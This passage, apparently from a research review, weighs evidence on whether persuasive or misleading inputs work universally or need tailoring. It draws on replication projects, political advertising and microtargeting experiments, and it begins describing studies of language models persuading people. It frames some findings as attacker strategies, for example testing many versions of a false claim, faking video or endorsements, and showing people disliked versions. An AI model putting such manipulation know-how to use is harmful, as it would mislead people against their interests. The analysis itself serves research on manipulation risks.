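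This makes it hard to learn about strong exploits from weak ones. Most of the 68 effects are small or absent, so the fact that they barely vary is weak evidence of how much an input powerful enough to be worth using would vary. A strong exploit may affect some populations much more than others. It could still be universal, because an effect that is twice as large in one place as in another can mislead most people in both.

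Variation between sites also does not by itself give an attacker a reason to tailor inputs. If people at one site respond half as strongly to every input as people at another, the effects of strong inputs differ more between the sites than the effects of weak ones, but the same input is still the best choice at both. Such proportional differences would produce the correlation between strength and tau, although it could also arise if different inputs work best at different sites.

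### Whether the sites were different enough

Replication projects are designed to keep everything the same except the participants and their surroundings. McShane, Tackett and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research*, therefore regard the heterogeneity in these projects as a lower bound. The average I-squared was 40% for the 14 effects that replicated in the 2014 project. Even when McShane and colleagues split 1,000 online participants by the day they took part, it averaged 21% for the nine effects with a nonzero estimate. By comparison, the median is above 70% in ordinary meta-analyses, which combine studies with different materials. Goldberg and van der Linden, in *The Importance of Heterogeneity in Large-Scale Replications*, object that the variation in the 2018 project does matter for failed replications, and want researchers to consider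 the historical, political and cultural circumstances of each study.

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, separated the variation due to populations from the variation due to experimental designs. They compared 70 meta-analyses across different populations with 11 in which researchers had randomly assigned people from one population to different experiments on the same hypothesis. For example, one set of 45 experiments tested whether competition affects moral behavior, each with a different design. In units of d, the median tau was 0.06 between populations and 0.23 between designs. The 0.23 is based on only two projects, and the 0.06 covers only the effects reported in units of d. The journal version (2024) keeps the conclusion that populations matter less than designs or the choices analysts make with the data.

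This suggests that an exploit is more reliable when it reuses a tested input than when it applies the same idea in a new form. In both kinds of anchoring experiment, an irrelevant number is meant to pull an estimate toward it, but one way of presenting the number gave effects above 1 and the other gave no effect at any typical site. An attacker who has tested a particular wording on a few hundred people has a good chance of it working on similar people in another country, while one who knows only the general principle may well fail.

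Researchers disagree about how similar they have to be. Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson (2025), in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, argue that any estimate of how much populations differ depends on which populations were sampled. The samples in the replication projects were rather alike. Most consisted of university students, and in the project by Klein and colleagues the average participant was 22 or 23 and about two thirds were women. A student in Warsaw may have more in common with a student in Chicago than with a pensioner in Warsaw. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al*, largely accept the theoretical point and agree that samples from elsewhere could differ more, but they dispute how large their critics say the differences are. The critics are right on the principle, because the small taus show that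 student populations resemble one another but are a weaker guide to old people, children or people who never went to school.

Two surveys of economic choices covered more varied populations. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, which describes how people depart from weighing outcomes by their probabilities. People give too much weight to certainty, for example, and are more willing to take risks to avoid losses than to make gains. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) tested the original choices on 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The original results held for 94% of the questions, though the effects were often weaker.

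In *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (2022), Ruggeri and colleagues offered 13,629 people in 61 countries choices between smaller sums soon and larger sums later. Five known inconsistencies in such choices appeared throughout the sample. People with lower incomes did not differ significantly from others in how often they showed these inconsistencies, although a country's economic inequality and people's wider financial circumstances were related to their choices. A seller can exploit an inconsistent choice, for example by moving a payment from today to next month, even though the choice is not a false belief.

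The dispute over the Müller-Lyer illusion also depends on who is in the sample. Segall and colleagues explained their results from the 1960s by proposing that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to read the fins as the corners of rooms and houses, so that one line looks farther away and therefore longer. Comparing students at different universities could not reveal this effect, because students everywhere grow up among corners. If Amir and Firestone are right in their 2025 reassessment that culture does not create the illusion, then the Müller-Lyer figure is no longer the best-known example of an input that misleads some populations but not others. But the new data from rural Namibia also cover several other illusions, so their being right about the Müller-Lyer figure would not prove that all populations see alike.

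### Equal averages and unequal people

A tau of zero means that sites have the same average effect. It does not mean that people have the same effect. Suppose that an input raises estimates by 5 points on average at every site, and consider three ways in which this could happen:

| Population | Effects on individuals | Average at every site | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 points for everyone | 5 | 0 |
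| B | 10 points for half, none for the other half | 5 | 0 |
| C | 15 points for 60%, −10 points for 40% | 5 | 0 |

In population A, the input is a universal exploit. In B, it works on half of the people, and in C, it pushes two in five people in the opposite direction from the one the attacker wants. A multi-laboratory project would report the same average and tau for all three.

The raw answers would hardly distinguish population A from population B. Suppose that answers without the input have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that a person's usual answer is unrelated to how strongly the input affects them. With the input, the standard deviation stays at 20 in A and rises to √(20² + 5²), or about 20.6, in B. In a group of 50 people, the measured standard deviation varies by about 2 points by chance, which is more than the difference between A and B.

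Comparing sites reveals differences between individuals only to the extent that the mix of people differs from site to site. If the share of vulnerable people in population B ranged from 40% at one site to 60% at another, the site averages would range from 4 to 6 points, while individual effects would still range from 0 to 10. Most student samples contain a similar mix of people, which is one reason to expect small taus even if individuals differ a great deal.

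For yes-or-no decisions, the published averages limit how many people an input can affect. In the shopping problem, 49% would make the trip for a discount on the cheap item and 32% for the same discount on the costly one. The framing must therefore change the decision of at least 17% of people, the difference between the two figures. It cannot win over more than 49%, because only 49% said yes when the discount was on the cheap item. Although the effect has almost the same average strength around the world, this framing does not work on most people.

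For correspondence bias, the averages in the two conditions differed by 6.5 points on a scale with a range of 14. A gap that large requires at least 47% of people to be affected, even if each of them moved from one end of the scale to the other. Smaller shifts would require a larger share, so the bias probably affects most people, but the averages alone do not prove it.

Participants in most of these experiments saw only one of the two versions, so the data cannot show how the difference between versions affected any one person. Klein and colleagues recorded personality, mood and the ability to resist an intuitive wrong answer, but left it to later researchers to test whether these measures predict who is misled.

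## Persuasion experiments that show everyone the same message

The replication projects compared sites with very similar participants, whereas experiments on political messages compare people who disagree about the message's subject, such as Democrats and Republicans watching an attack on a Republican. If messages generally had to fit their audience, their effects should differ between these groups. These experiments are only indirect evidence about exploits, though, because a voter who changes her mind after an advertisement may have learned something true.

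### Forty-nine advertisements from one campaign

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, repeated an experiment in 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. Each time, the polling company YouGov recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans, who watched one or two campaign advertisements or, in the control group, an advertisement for car insurance. Participants then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they would vote. The 59 experiments included 49 advertisements and 34,000 people.

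On average, an advertisement moved its target's rating by 0.05 points in the direction its makers wanted. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The standard deviation of the effects across experiments was 0.07 points for ratings and 2 percentage points for votes. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and an advertisement tested in several different weeks worked about equally well each time. Compared with Republicans' ratings, Democrats' moved 0.035 points more (standard error 0.035) and independents' moved 0.023 points more (standard error 0.051).

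Coppock and colleagues' data show that the advertisements had consistently small effects, but not that their effectiveness "does not vary greatly from person to person", as they conclude. A standard error of 0.035 is too large to rule out that Democrats responded by 0.10 points more than Republicans, which is twice the average effect. In one of the four tests for heterogeneity, which divided participants by party and by whether they lived in a battleground state, the effects on ratings varied more than chance would produce (p = 0.0002). Their estimated standard deviation was 0.15 points, almost three times the average effect. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, about a third of the combinations of advertisement and group moved ratings in the wrong direction, though nearly all the effects would still be smaller than 0.4 points on a five-point scale.

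Some of this variation depended on whether the advertisement matched the viewer's party. Pro-Democratic advertisements moved Democrats' ratings by 0.11 points and their voting intentions by 2.7 percentage points in the intended direction. Pro-Republican advertisements moved Democrats' ratings by 0.03 points and their voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in the opposite direction to the one intended, although both of these shifts could be due to chance. Republicans' ratings moved by 0.04 or 0.05 points whichever party the advertisement favored.

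The series also shows how researchers can see heterogeneity where there is none. If journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen one advertisement backfire badly in May, then one succeed and two backfire in October. Researchers would probably have proposed a theory to explain why the effects differed.

### The case for persuasion in parallel

Coppock (2021) extends the claim from advertisements to arguments about policy in *Persuasion in Parallel*. He argues that people who disagree respond to persuasive information in the same direction and by about the same amount, however far apart they start. A typical opinion piece or video moves people by around five percentage points, and a third to a half of that effect remains after ten days.

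The strong form of the thesis is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, which Coppock considers trivial to refute. The weak form is that there is no backlash, where information that persuades one group pushes another the opposite way. Coppock found no backlash in any of the experiments in his book, and he cites work by Porter and Wood that found none in tests of more than fifty corrections of false claims.

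In one experiment, Coppock and two coauthors recruited 860 online workers and 518 policy professionals, such as congressional staff and journalists. Some participants read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favor of a flat income tax of 14.5%, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated a flat tax on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much the article raised support, with standard errors in parentheses.

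| Sample | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 1.13 (0.20) | 0.54 (0.15) |
| Policy professionals | 0.52 (0.25) | 0.29 (0.20) |

All four groups moved toward the flat tax, although the shift among Democratic professionals could be due to chance. Among the online workers, Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a guide from a network of experimental researchers, explains how to test such a gap by comparing it with its standard error. The gap here is 0.59 points with a standard error of 0.25, so it is probably real. Because the experiment used only one article, we can't tell whether Republicans were easier to persuade in general or whether a Republican senator's article appealed to them more.

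Coppock thinks people believe in backlash because they confuse disliking a message with resisting it. In a 2019 draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, he imagines a progressive whose uncle argues for a border wall over Thanksgiving dinner. Her liking for the uncle falls from 90 to 8 on a 100-point scale, yet her support for other border security rises from 20 to 25, because some of his arguments had an effect. Her support for the wall itself drops from 2 to 1. Coppock attributes that drop to a group cue, a signal about which groups support a position, because she now associates the wall with people she can't stand.

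### What the critics object to

*Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023) is a discussion of the book among five political scientists. Coppock convened it but did not take part in the argument, so his answers have to come from his other writing.

John Sides asked whether persuasion is still parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other. Coppock answers in the book that such differences are rarely large enough to matter politically. He adds that two groups may change their underlying attitudes equally but their survey answers unequally, because someone who already chose 7 out of 7 can't give a higher answer. This is not a strong objection to universal exploits, because an input that moves one group half as far as another can still be the best input for both, as with differences between sites.

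Sides and Eunji Kim raised the more serious objection that Coppock sets group cues aside, although most real political messages contain them. Coppock agrees that group cues are powerful and can move opposing groups in opposite directions. *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship* (Coppock, 2025) reanalyzes another team's experiments and finds that a party's endorsement raises support for a policy among its own voters and lowers it among its opponents. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of both backlash and parallel persuasion during the COVID-19 pandemic. James Druckman partly defended the book by pointing to studies in which arguments persuaded people even when party cues opposed those arguments.

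This exclusion is reasonable in a book about information, but it limits what readers can learn from the book about exploits. Someone who wants to mislead people can, instead of using arguments, invent an endorsement from a politician they trust. The match part of the endorsement's effect is large enough to reverse the effect's direction.

Diana Mutz wondered how parallel movement could lead to consensus, since it doesn't close the gap between the two sides. Andrew Little added that the sides might drift apart if they see different information. This is compatible with Coppock's view that the existing gap between the parties comes mainly from group cues and differences in what people have been exposed to.

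Druckman also objected that the book does not examine people's motivation or their ability to process an argument, both of which may affect how they respond. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck had already conceded a similar limitation in their study of advertisements. They spent their budget on many short surveys instead of fewer long ones, so they had no room to measure personality or interest in politics. They also noted that finding no differences by these traits would not prove that everyone responds alike, because a trait nobody has thought of could still matter.

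Finally, Sides doubted that researchers can learn much about public opinion from survey experiments, because the experiments force people to read things they might never have chosen to read. In the 2019 draft, Coppock treats the survival of effects for days or weeks as a sign that they are real and not artifacts of the experiment. Their persistence is a fair answer to the charge that participants just tell researchers what they want to hear, but it does not show who would have read the article outside the experiment.

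### Strong messages have to be found by testing

If most people respond to a message in roughly the same way, a persuader should look for a strong message before a suitable audience. The archive of 146 campaign experiments that Hewitt and colleagues analyzed shows how much a stronger message can gain. Campaigns used a commercial platform to test 617 advertisements, all supporting Democrats or attacking Republicans, before deciding which to run. The archive includes every eligible experiment on the platform, so campaigns could not leave out unfavorable results. The table gives effects on voting intentions in percentage points. The standard deviations are for the true effects, after removing sampling noise.

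| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation between advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly Congress and state offices | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, offices below president | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The standard deviation was about half the average effect. With that much variation, a campaign that could identify the best of 20 advertisements would on average get almost twice the effect of a typical one.

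Theory is little help in predicting which advertisements will persuade best. Research assistants coded the advertisements for features that academics and consultants consider important, such as tone, emotion, the type of speaker and the use of facts. Hewitt and colleagues then checked whether each feature predicted success across the different sets of elections. Only one of 39 checks gave a consistent and significant result. In both sets of 2020 elections, pushier advertisements improved candidates' ratings more than other advertisements did, but they did not win more votes. Together, all the main hypotheses explained at most about a third of the variation in advertisements' success within any one set of elections, and often much less.

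Testing advertisements works better. Hewitt and colleagues reanalyzed experiments that had tested the same policy advertisements twice, six months apart, and found that the advertisements that did better the first time tended to do better the second time. In their simulations, a Senate campaign gets the most votes by spending 10% to 13% of its media budget on experiments. Testing gains about 15,000 votes for a campaign with $5 million to spend, and about 1,600 for one with $1 million. These figures assume that differences between advertisements shrink in proportion when they move from a survey to television, an assumption nobody has properly tested.

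The same procedure would work for misleading messages. Someone could write twenty versions of a false claim, test them on a few thousand people and send the most persuasive one to everybody, without knowing anything about the recipients. Hewitt and colleagues found that some advertisements were more persuasive than others among men, among women and within each party. A universal exploit would require the same advertisement to be the most persuasive in every group, which this finding does not establish.

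Commercial experiments show a similar pattern. Hewitt and colleagues cite an analysis by Berman and Van den Bulte of 4,964 experiments on website design. The average effect was practically zero, and effects varied between experiments with a standard deviation of 0.043 standard units. An effect of that size is tiny for any one visitor but can be worth money on a busy website.

Some features of a message have stable effects. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested 48 political advertisements and 24 clips about COVID-19 on 7,609 Americans. For each message, participants watched the video, read a detailed transcript or saw neither. Reading the transcript moved attitudes by 0.07 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.14 for the COVID-19 clips. Watching the video instead moved them a further 0.08 and 0.11. Video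 had a larger advantage over text in making people believe that the events in the message had really happened, at 0.26 and 0.28 standard deviations.

The advantage of video over text was similar across messages, and Wittenberg and colleagues found no consistent differences by age, party, political knowledge or the tendency to think before answering. So using video to make a fake event look real may be a fairly universal way to get people to believe it happened, though the clips in this study were genuine. The stability applies to the difference between video and text, not to the persuasive effect of each message. The statistical model also pulls the estimates for individual messages toward the average, which makes them better predictions but makes the messages look more alike. Each participant saw only three or four messages on average, far too few to measure how video affects any one person.

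### Why differences between people are hard to detect

Experiments that are large enough to measure an average effect are usually too small to compare groups. Suppose that half of N people see a message and that individual answers have standard deviation σ. The standard errors are then:

average effect: 2σ/√N

difference in effect between two equal groups: 4σ/√N

The second is twice as large because each group has only half the people and the errors of both groups add up. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many.

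The standard deviation for votes is about 50 percentage points. An experiment therefore needs about 160,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.7 points, and 2.6 million for the same chance of detecting a 0.35-point difference in the effect between two parties. Controlling for people's earlier opinions reduces both numbers, but detecting the difference still takes sixteen times as many people as detecting the average effect. When such a study finds no difference between the parties, it has usually ruled out only differences that are large relative to the average effect.

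The problem is worse if people differ in ways that nobody recorded, because comparing parties or sites can detect those differences only if the mix of people varies between them. If an advertisement made 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans 1.4 percentage points more likely to support a candidate and had no effect on the rest, the average effects in the two parties would differ by only 0.14 points. An experiment would need about 16 million people to detect that difference.

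Bryan, Tipton and Yeager argue in *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution* (2021) that the effects of interventions commonly depend on the people and the setting, and that studies hide this when they report one average from a convenience sample. But von Hippel and Schuetze warn in *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (2025) that researchers who look for such differences can easily mislead themselves. The political experiments are compatible with both positions. They make large differences between parties unlikely for ordinary advertisements, but provide very little evidence about differences within a party.

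The effects may also look alike because they are all small. If a message in the 2016 series had no effect on Democrats and twice the average effect on Republicans, the gap would have been only a tenth of a point on the rating scale. The multi-laboratory replications suggest that stronger effects vary more in absolute terms. If false stories could shift votes by 20 points, and their effects varied in the same proportion as those of the campaign advertisements, the standard deviation would be about 10 points.

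### What a small shift in votes means for individuals

As in the shopping problem from the replication projects, average voting intentions only set lower and upper limits on how many people a message affected. An advertisement that raises a candidate's support from 50% to 50.7% won over seven voters in a thousand if it put nobody off, and more if it put some off. The averages alone do not exclude even the implausible upper limit, where it converted all 500 opponents in each thousand and lost 493 of the candidate's 500 supporters.

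Even if a message pushes everyone equally hard (persuasion in parallel), it can change their behavior very unequally. *Inferring Effect Ordering Without Causal Effect Estimation* (2022) notes that interventions tend to have the most effect on people who are near the tipping point of a decision. A message that shifts everyone's attitude slightly will change the votes of only those few. An exploit could likewise push everyone in the same direction but change the decisions of only the people who were already close to switching, and those may be different people for each decision.

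Product advertising has the same structure, since most people who see an advertisement buy nothing. In *Latent Stratification for Incrementality Experiments*, Berman and Feit developed a method for such data that sorts customers into hidden groups by what they would do with and without the advertisement. No one can observe both outcomes for the same customer, so the groups depend on a statistical model's assumptions.

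Jun and Lee (2019), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, use a measure that leaves out people who were already convinced. Their persuasion rate is the share of people who take an action after a message, among those who would not have taken it otherwise. If the message puts nobody off, the rate is

θ = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

where p₀ is the share who would take the action without the message and p₁ the share with it. For the advertisement that raises support from 50% to 50.7%, this gives 1.4%. The calculation is simple in a survey experiment, where almost everyone watches what the researchers show them. In the 2016 series, over 90% of the people who saw campaign advertisements remembered doing so. Outside experiments, people choose what to watch and read, and those who pick up a message may respond differently from those who ignore it.

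Jun and Lee illustrate this with a field experiment that offered people free subscriptions to *The Washington Post* before a 2005 election for governor. In their sample of 701 people, 34.6% of those offered a subscription reported voting for the Democrat, compared with 29.6% of the control group. Many people ignored the free newspaper, and many in the control group read a newspaper anyway, so the data only show that the persuasion rate of regular newspaper reading was between 7% and 63% for the whole sample. The estimate was 81% for people who became regular readers because of the offer. Because this is above the upper limit for the whole sample, Jun and Lee conclude that people differ greatly in how persuadable they are.

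The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The 80% confidence interval around the 81% runs from 12% to 100%, and the one for the whole sample runs from 3% to 66%, so the two overlap from 12% to 66%. The offer raised the share of regular newspaper readers only from 50% to 56%, so the estimate describes about one participant in sixteen. It also assumes that the free subscription influenced votes only by turning non-readers into readers. Some people who already read another newspaper probably switched to the *Post*, and if switching made them likelier to vote for the Democrat, the calculation wrongly attributes their votes to the new readers.

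## Experiments that match existing messages to groups of people

A campaign that has tested several messages can send everyone the one that did best overall, or work out which message suits each group and send them that one. Experiments that compare these two strategies directly estimate the gain from tailoring. Like other persuasion experiments, they are only indirect evidence about exploits.

### One trait was enough

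Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough test of this kind in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They first trained a model on more than 23,000 people's reactions to videos about an immigration bill (the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021) and universal basic income. In the second phase, they used the model to pick videos for new participants based on one to four of their traits, and compared these videos with the single best video and a random one.

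The matched videos were about 70% more effective than the best single video. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman 2023), a review of such studies, reports that the matched videos were also 200% more effective than an arbitrary video. So if an arbitrary video moved opinion by 1 point, the best single video moved it by about 1.8 points and the matched videos by 3. Matching therefore added more than choosing the best single video did. A 70% gain can still be small in absolute terms. If the best single video moved support by 5 points, which is typical of arguments about policy, matching would add 3.5 points.

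Recruiting new people for the second phase kept measurement noise from inflating the estimated benefit of matching. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (2026) points out that reusing the same data would also bias the estimate for the best single message, because researchers pick that message for its high score in that data.

The advantage of matching differed substantially between the two policies. It also shrank in a second experiment, where the videos covered several issues instead of one and the traits included race, education and political knowledge. According to Druckman, the matched videos in that experiment did no better than the best single video.

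Matching messages to people on one trait, such as party, worked as well as matching on several, such as ideology, age and moral values. This suggests that the match part of the effect exists but depends mostly on one broad trait.

Finer matches may also exist that the model could not find. Druckman counts 26 messages in the stock, so at most about 900 people saw each one in the first phase. Four yes-or-no traits would divide those 900 into 16 groups of about 55. The average of 55 answers has a standard error of 1/√55, or 0.13 standard deviations, almost as large as the whole effect of an ordinary political video. A model that pools information across groups does better, but it still has to detect differences between effects that are themselves hard to detect.

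More data may not solve the problem. *Policy Learning with Weak Signals* (2026) studies the experiments that digital firms run, in which effects are small relative to noise even with millions of users. It proves that no method can then guarantee results close to those of the best personalized policy. Simpler rules that smooth out the differences between people can still do better than treating everyone alike. A persuader in this position would gain something from coarse matching but little from fine matching, whether or not people differ in fine ways.

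In at least one case, matching on more traits did help. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* matched messages about saving energy to people who were choosing light bulbs, and measured the average energy intensity of their choices, where lower is better. Matching on ten traits lowered the average only from 1.87 under the best single message to 1.86, while matching on twenty lowered it from 1.88 to 1.84. A drop of 0.01 can correspond to a cut of more than 0.5% in energy use, so even the smaller gain might be worth having.

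### Five advertisements against Joe Biden

In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa found a gain from matching ads to people that their party affiliation could hardly explain. On October 28, 2020, six days before the presidential election, 1,500 people each watched one of five real Trump campaign ads, assigned at random. One said Biden would take people's guns, another accused his son of corruption, and a third said Biden had neglected veterans. A model then learned how responses depended on nine traits, including age, race, income and ideology. The next 900 people each watched the ad that the model predicted would most hurt their opinion of Biden.

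Among the 586 people who supported neither party and had not yet voted, matched advertisements raised the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 percentage points and lowered the share who intended to vote for him by 7.1 points, compared with random advertisements. Matching had no clear effect on Democrats, on Republicans or on the sample as a whole. If the effect on the unaligned group is real, the matching must have used traits other than party, since no one in that group supported either one.

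These numbers are hard to believe. In the archive of 617 campaign advertisements, the average presidential advertisement in 2020 moved voting intentions by 0.8 points. The gain from choosing well among five advertisements would then have been almost nine times the full effect of an average one. Unaligned voters may be easier to move, but when one small group out of three stands out, its result is more likely to be exaggerated. The effect on voting intentions also loses statistical significance under a different standard model (p = 0.08). A lesser concern is that people entered the random or the matched group according to when they took the survey, but the switch took less than an hour, and Jacobs-Harukawa found no systematic differences between the two groups.

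The comparison with random advertisements also leaves the tailoring gain unknown. Jacobs-Harukawa tried to separate the benefit of matching from the benefit of showing the better advertisements more often. The mix of advertisements hardly changed between the two stages, and he attributed 98% of the effect on unaligned voters to matching. But an unchanged mix does not show that matching beats the best single advertisement. Suppose that there are two advertisements and two equally large groups, with these effects in points:

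| Advertisement | Effect on group 1 | Effect on group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Random assignment moves people by 7.25 points on average. Matching, with A sent to group 1 and B to group 2, moves everyone by 10 points. Each advertisement reaches half the audience in both cases, so under this method the whole 2.75-point improvement would count as the effect of matching. But sending A to everybody moves people by 9.5 points on average, so tailoring adds only half a point.

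Jacobs-Harukawa chose advertisements that addressed different audiences and seemed unlikely to include an overall winner, which makes a result as lopsided as this example less likely. His model also predicted that no single advertisement was best for everyone. But those predictions came from about 300 people per advertisement, so some of the apparent differences in which advertisement was best for whom are bound to be noise.

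### When the fitted message loses

The tailoring gain cannot, by definition, be negative, because a perfectly informed persuader could always send everyone the best single message. When tailored messages do worse than a single message in practice, the persuader has misjudged the audience.

*Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?* (Sorace, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), a British study of climate policy, divided a message into seven components, such as an emotional opening and a proposal for transport. A representative sample chose between pairs of randomly assembled messages. The researchers used these choices to build one broadly appealing message and to train a model to assemble a message for each person in a new sample.

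The broad message, which promised energy security, tax incentives and public investment, raised support for net zero policies from 42% in the control group to 52%. Overall, it beat the individually fitted messages, which did better only among people who already favored climate action. A likely reason for its overall advantage is that everyone's choices helped to identify it, while the model estimated each person's preferences from the choices of similar people. People may also like a message without being persuaded by it, and the model estimated only what they liked.

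Messages that the model expected people to dislike lowered support more than well-liked ones raised it. Sorace and colleagues conclude that fitting messages to individuals is more useful for turning people against a policy than for winning them over. A dishonest opponent of a policy could exploit this by showing each person the version they like least. But the experiment did not test showing everyone the same message, designed to put off as many people as possible, so it cannot show that such an opponent needs to tailor messages.

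### Matching advertisements to personality

The best-known claim for matching concerns personality. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), by Sandra Matz and colleagues, reports three field experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers used people's digital footprints to infer how extraverted or how open to new experiences they were, then showed them advertisements written for people either high or low in that trait. Matched advertisements drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones.

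In 2018 Dean Eckles and two coauthors objected that the experiments had not randomized who saw which advertisement. Facebook's delivery system picks viewers from the audience an advertiser specifies, favoring people it predicts will respond. The introverts who saw the advertisement for introverts may therefore have differed from the introverts who saw the one for extraverts. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimization was highly unlikely to explain their results.

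The reply answers only part of the criticism. If the system found better customers for one advertisement, that advertisement would do better in both audiences, and the advantage would cancel out when the researchers compared matched with mismatched pairs. But a system that learns who clicks on what could also find especially willing viewers for each advertisement within its matching audience, which would look just like an effect of personality. Only random assignment of individuals could rule this out, so the critics have the stronger case.

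Even with random assignment, a comparison with mismatched advertisements would overstate the gain from tailoring. If two advertisements each get 110 clicks from the matching audience and 90 from an equally large mismatched one, matching brings 22% more clicks than mismatching, but only 10% more than showing either advertisement to everybody.

Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm, claimed it could influence voters by matching advertisements to their personalities. It used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 American election. No public randomized test of its advertisements exists, so the evidence that its method could work comes from experiments by other researchers.

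Some later work does find an advantage for personality-matched political messages. In three studies by Carrella and colleagues, pop-up warnings that an advertisement might be targeting people did not eliminate this advantage. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, describes a reanalysis of a personality-matching study in which the differences between people were huge, the differences between advertisements were smaller, and the effect of personalization was much smaller still. This order is consistent with the match part being the smallest of the three, although the differences between people also include differences in opinion that no advertisement caused.

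Stafford also argues that campaign workers misjudge advertisements because they can't discount their own reactions. Young, urban and highly political staff assume that what persuades them will also persuade undecided voters. A persuader who matches messages to people by intuition may therefore do worse than one who doesn't match them at all.

### Values, language and party

Psychological theory offers other ways to match messages to audiences, but most are unreliable. One popular approach is to frame a policy in terms of the audience's moral values, for example by telling conservatives that pollution defiles nature. Druckman cites experiments in which this made conservatives more supportive of environmental laws, and others in which religious or economic arguments had no effect on their support for climate policy. In *What's at stake in political messaging?*, Hewitt (2022) tested such theories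 in large online experiments and found mixed results across issues. However, one message could be many times more effective than another with the same goal. The choice of message therefore made a large difference overall, while the effect of matching it to an audience was unpredictable, at least for differences between people that theory can identify in advance.

Openly addressing a group can also put off people outside it. Druckman describes work by Hersh and Schaffner, who found that appeals to groups such as Latinos or born-again Christians had little effect on members of those groups within each party and repelled people outside them. Flores and Coppock compared Spanish advertisements with identical ones in English. The Spanish versions won over bilingual viewers but lost support among people who spoke only English. Language divides people about as coarsely as party does, and here the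 match part of the effect was large enough to reverse the result between the two audiences.

A campaign can use the same message for two groups even when it affects them in opposite ways. Aggarwal et al. (2023) studied an $8.9 million campaign that showed social media advertisements against Donald Trump to voters in five states for eight months. The experiment included 2 million people. On average, the advertisements did not detectably change turnout. They raised it by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned toward Biden (standard error 0.2) and lowered it by 0.3 points among people who leaned toward Trump (standard error 0.3). Both changes would help Biden, so the campaign had no reason to withhold the advertisements from either group.

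### Matching the speaker

Persuaders can also keep the message the same and choose a messenger who resembles the listener. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) combined eight American experiments with 6,139 observations. In six of them, canvassers went door to door to discuss transgender rights, immigration or abortion. In the other two, Democrats and Republicans talked by video. People were paired at random, so the researchers could compare pairs who shared a race, gender or age group with pairs who did not.

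In a survey of academics and campaign workers, 80% expected canvassers to be more persuasive with voters of their own race. The canvassing moved attitudes by about 0.10 standard deviations on average, and having a canvasser of the same race as the voter added 0.007 (standard error 0.028). Sharing a gender or an age group made no clear difference either. The video conversations had a larger average effect, about 0.33 standard deviations, but none of these matches mattered there either.

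Broockman and colleagues calculate that matching canvassers to voters would have to add 0.10 standard deviations to be worth its cost. The confidence interval for matching by race has an upper end of 0.06, which rules out a gain that large. But a gain of 0.06 would still be 60% of the average effect, nearly as large in proportion as the gain from matched videos. The estimate for voters of color alone has a standard error of 0.087, so it is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

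The topic often had nothing to do with the trait the two people shared. A canvasser's age may not matter in a conversation about immigration but could matter in one about pensions. The conversations also made people think about what they were hearing, and psychologists expect listeners who think hard to pay less attention to who is speaking. A scammer who claims to come from the victim's home town usually wants a quick decision from someone who isn't thinking hard, and we can learn little from these experiments about how well a shared trait works in that situation.

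## Experiments in which AI tailors its persuasion to one person

A language model can write a new message for each person at almost no extra cost, whereas a campaign that matches videos to voters can only choose from the videos it has. The model could therefore exploit a fit between message and person that no existing set of messages offers. Most experiments on such tailoring concern political opinions, and a change in opinion doesn't show that anyone was misled. Some researchers also checked whether the AI's claims were true, so their work is more informative about exploits than most persuasion research.

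### What personal data add

The largest test comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), which collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The model tried to move them toward one side of one of 707 issues. The most advanced models moved opinions by roughly 8 to 12 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation.

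The researchers personalized these conversations in three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it to the model's instructions. They also trained some models further on successful conversations, paired with this information and nine more facts about the participant, such as age, gender and political party. Finally, they built a reward model, a separate model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be to the participant. It used all of the personal data to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn.

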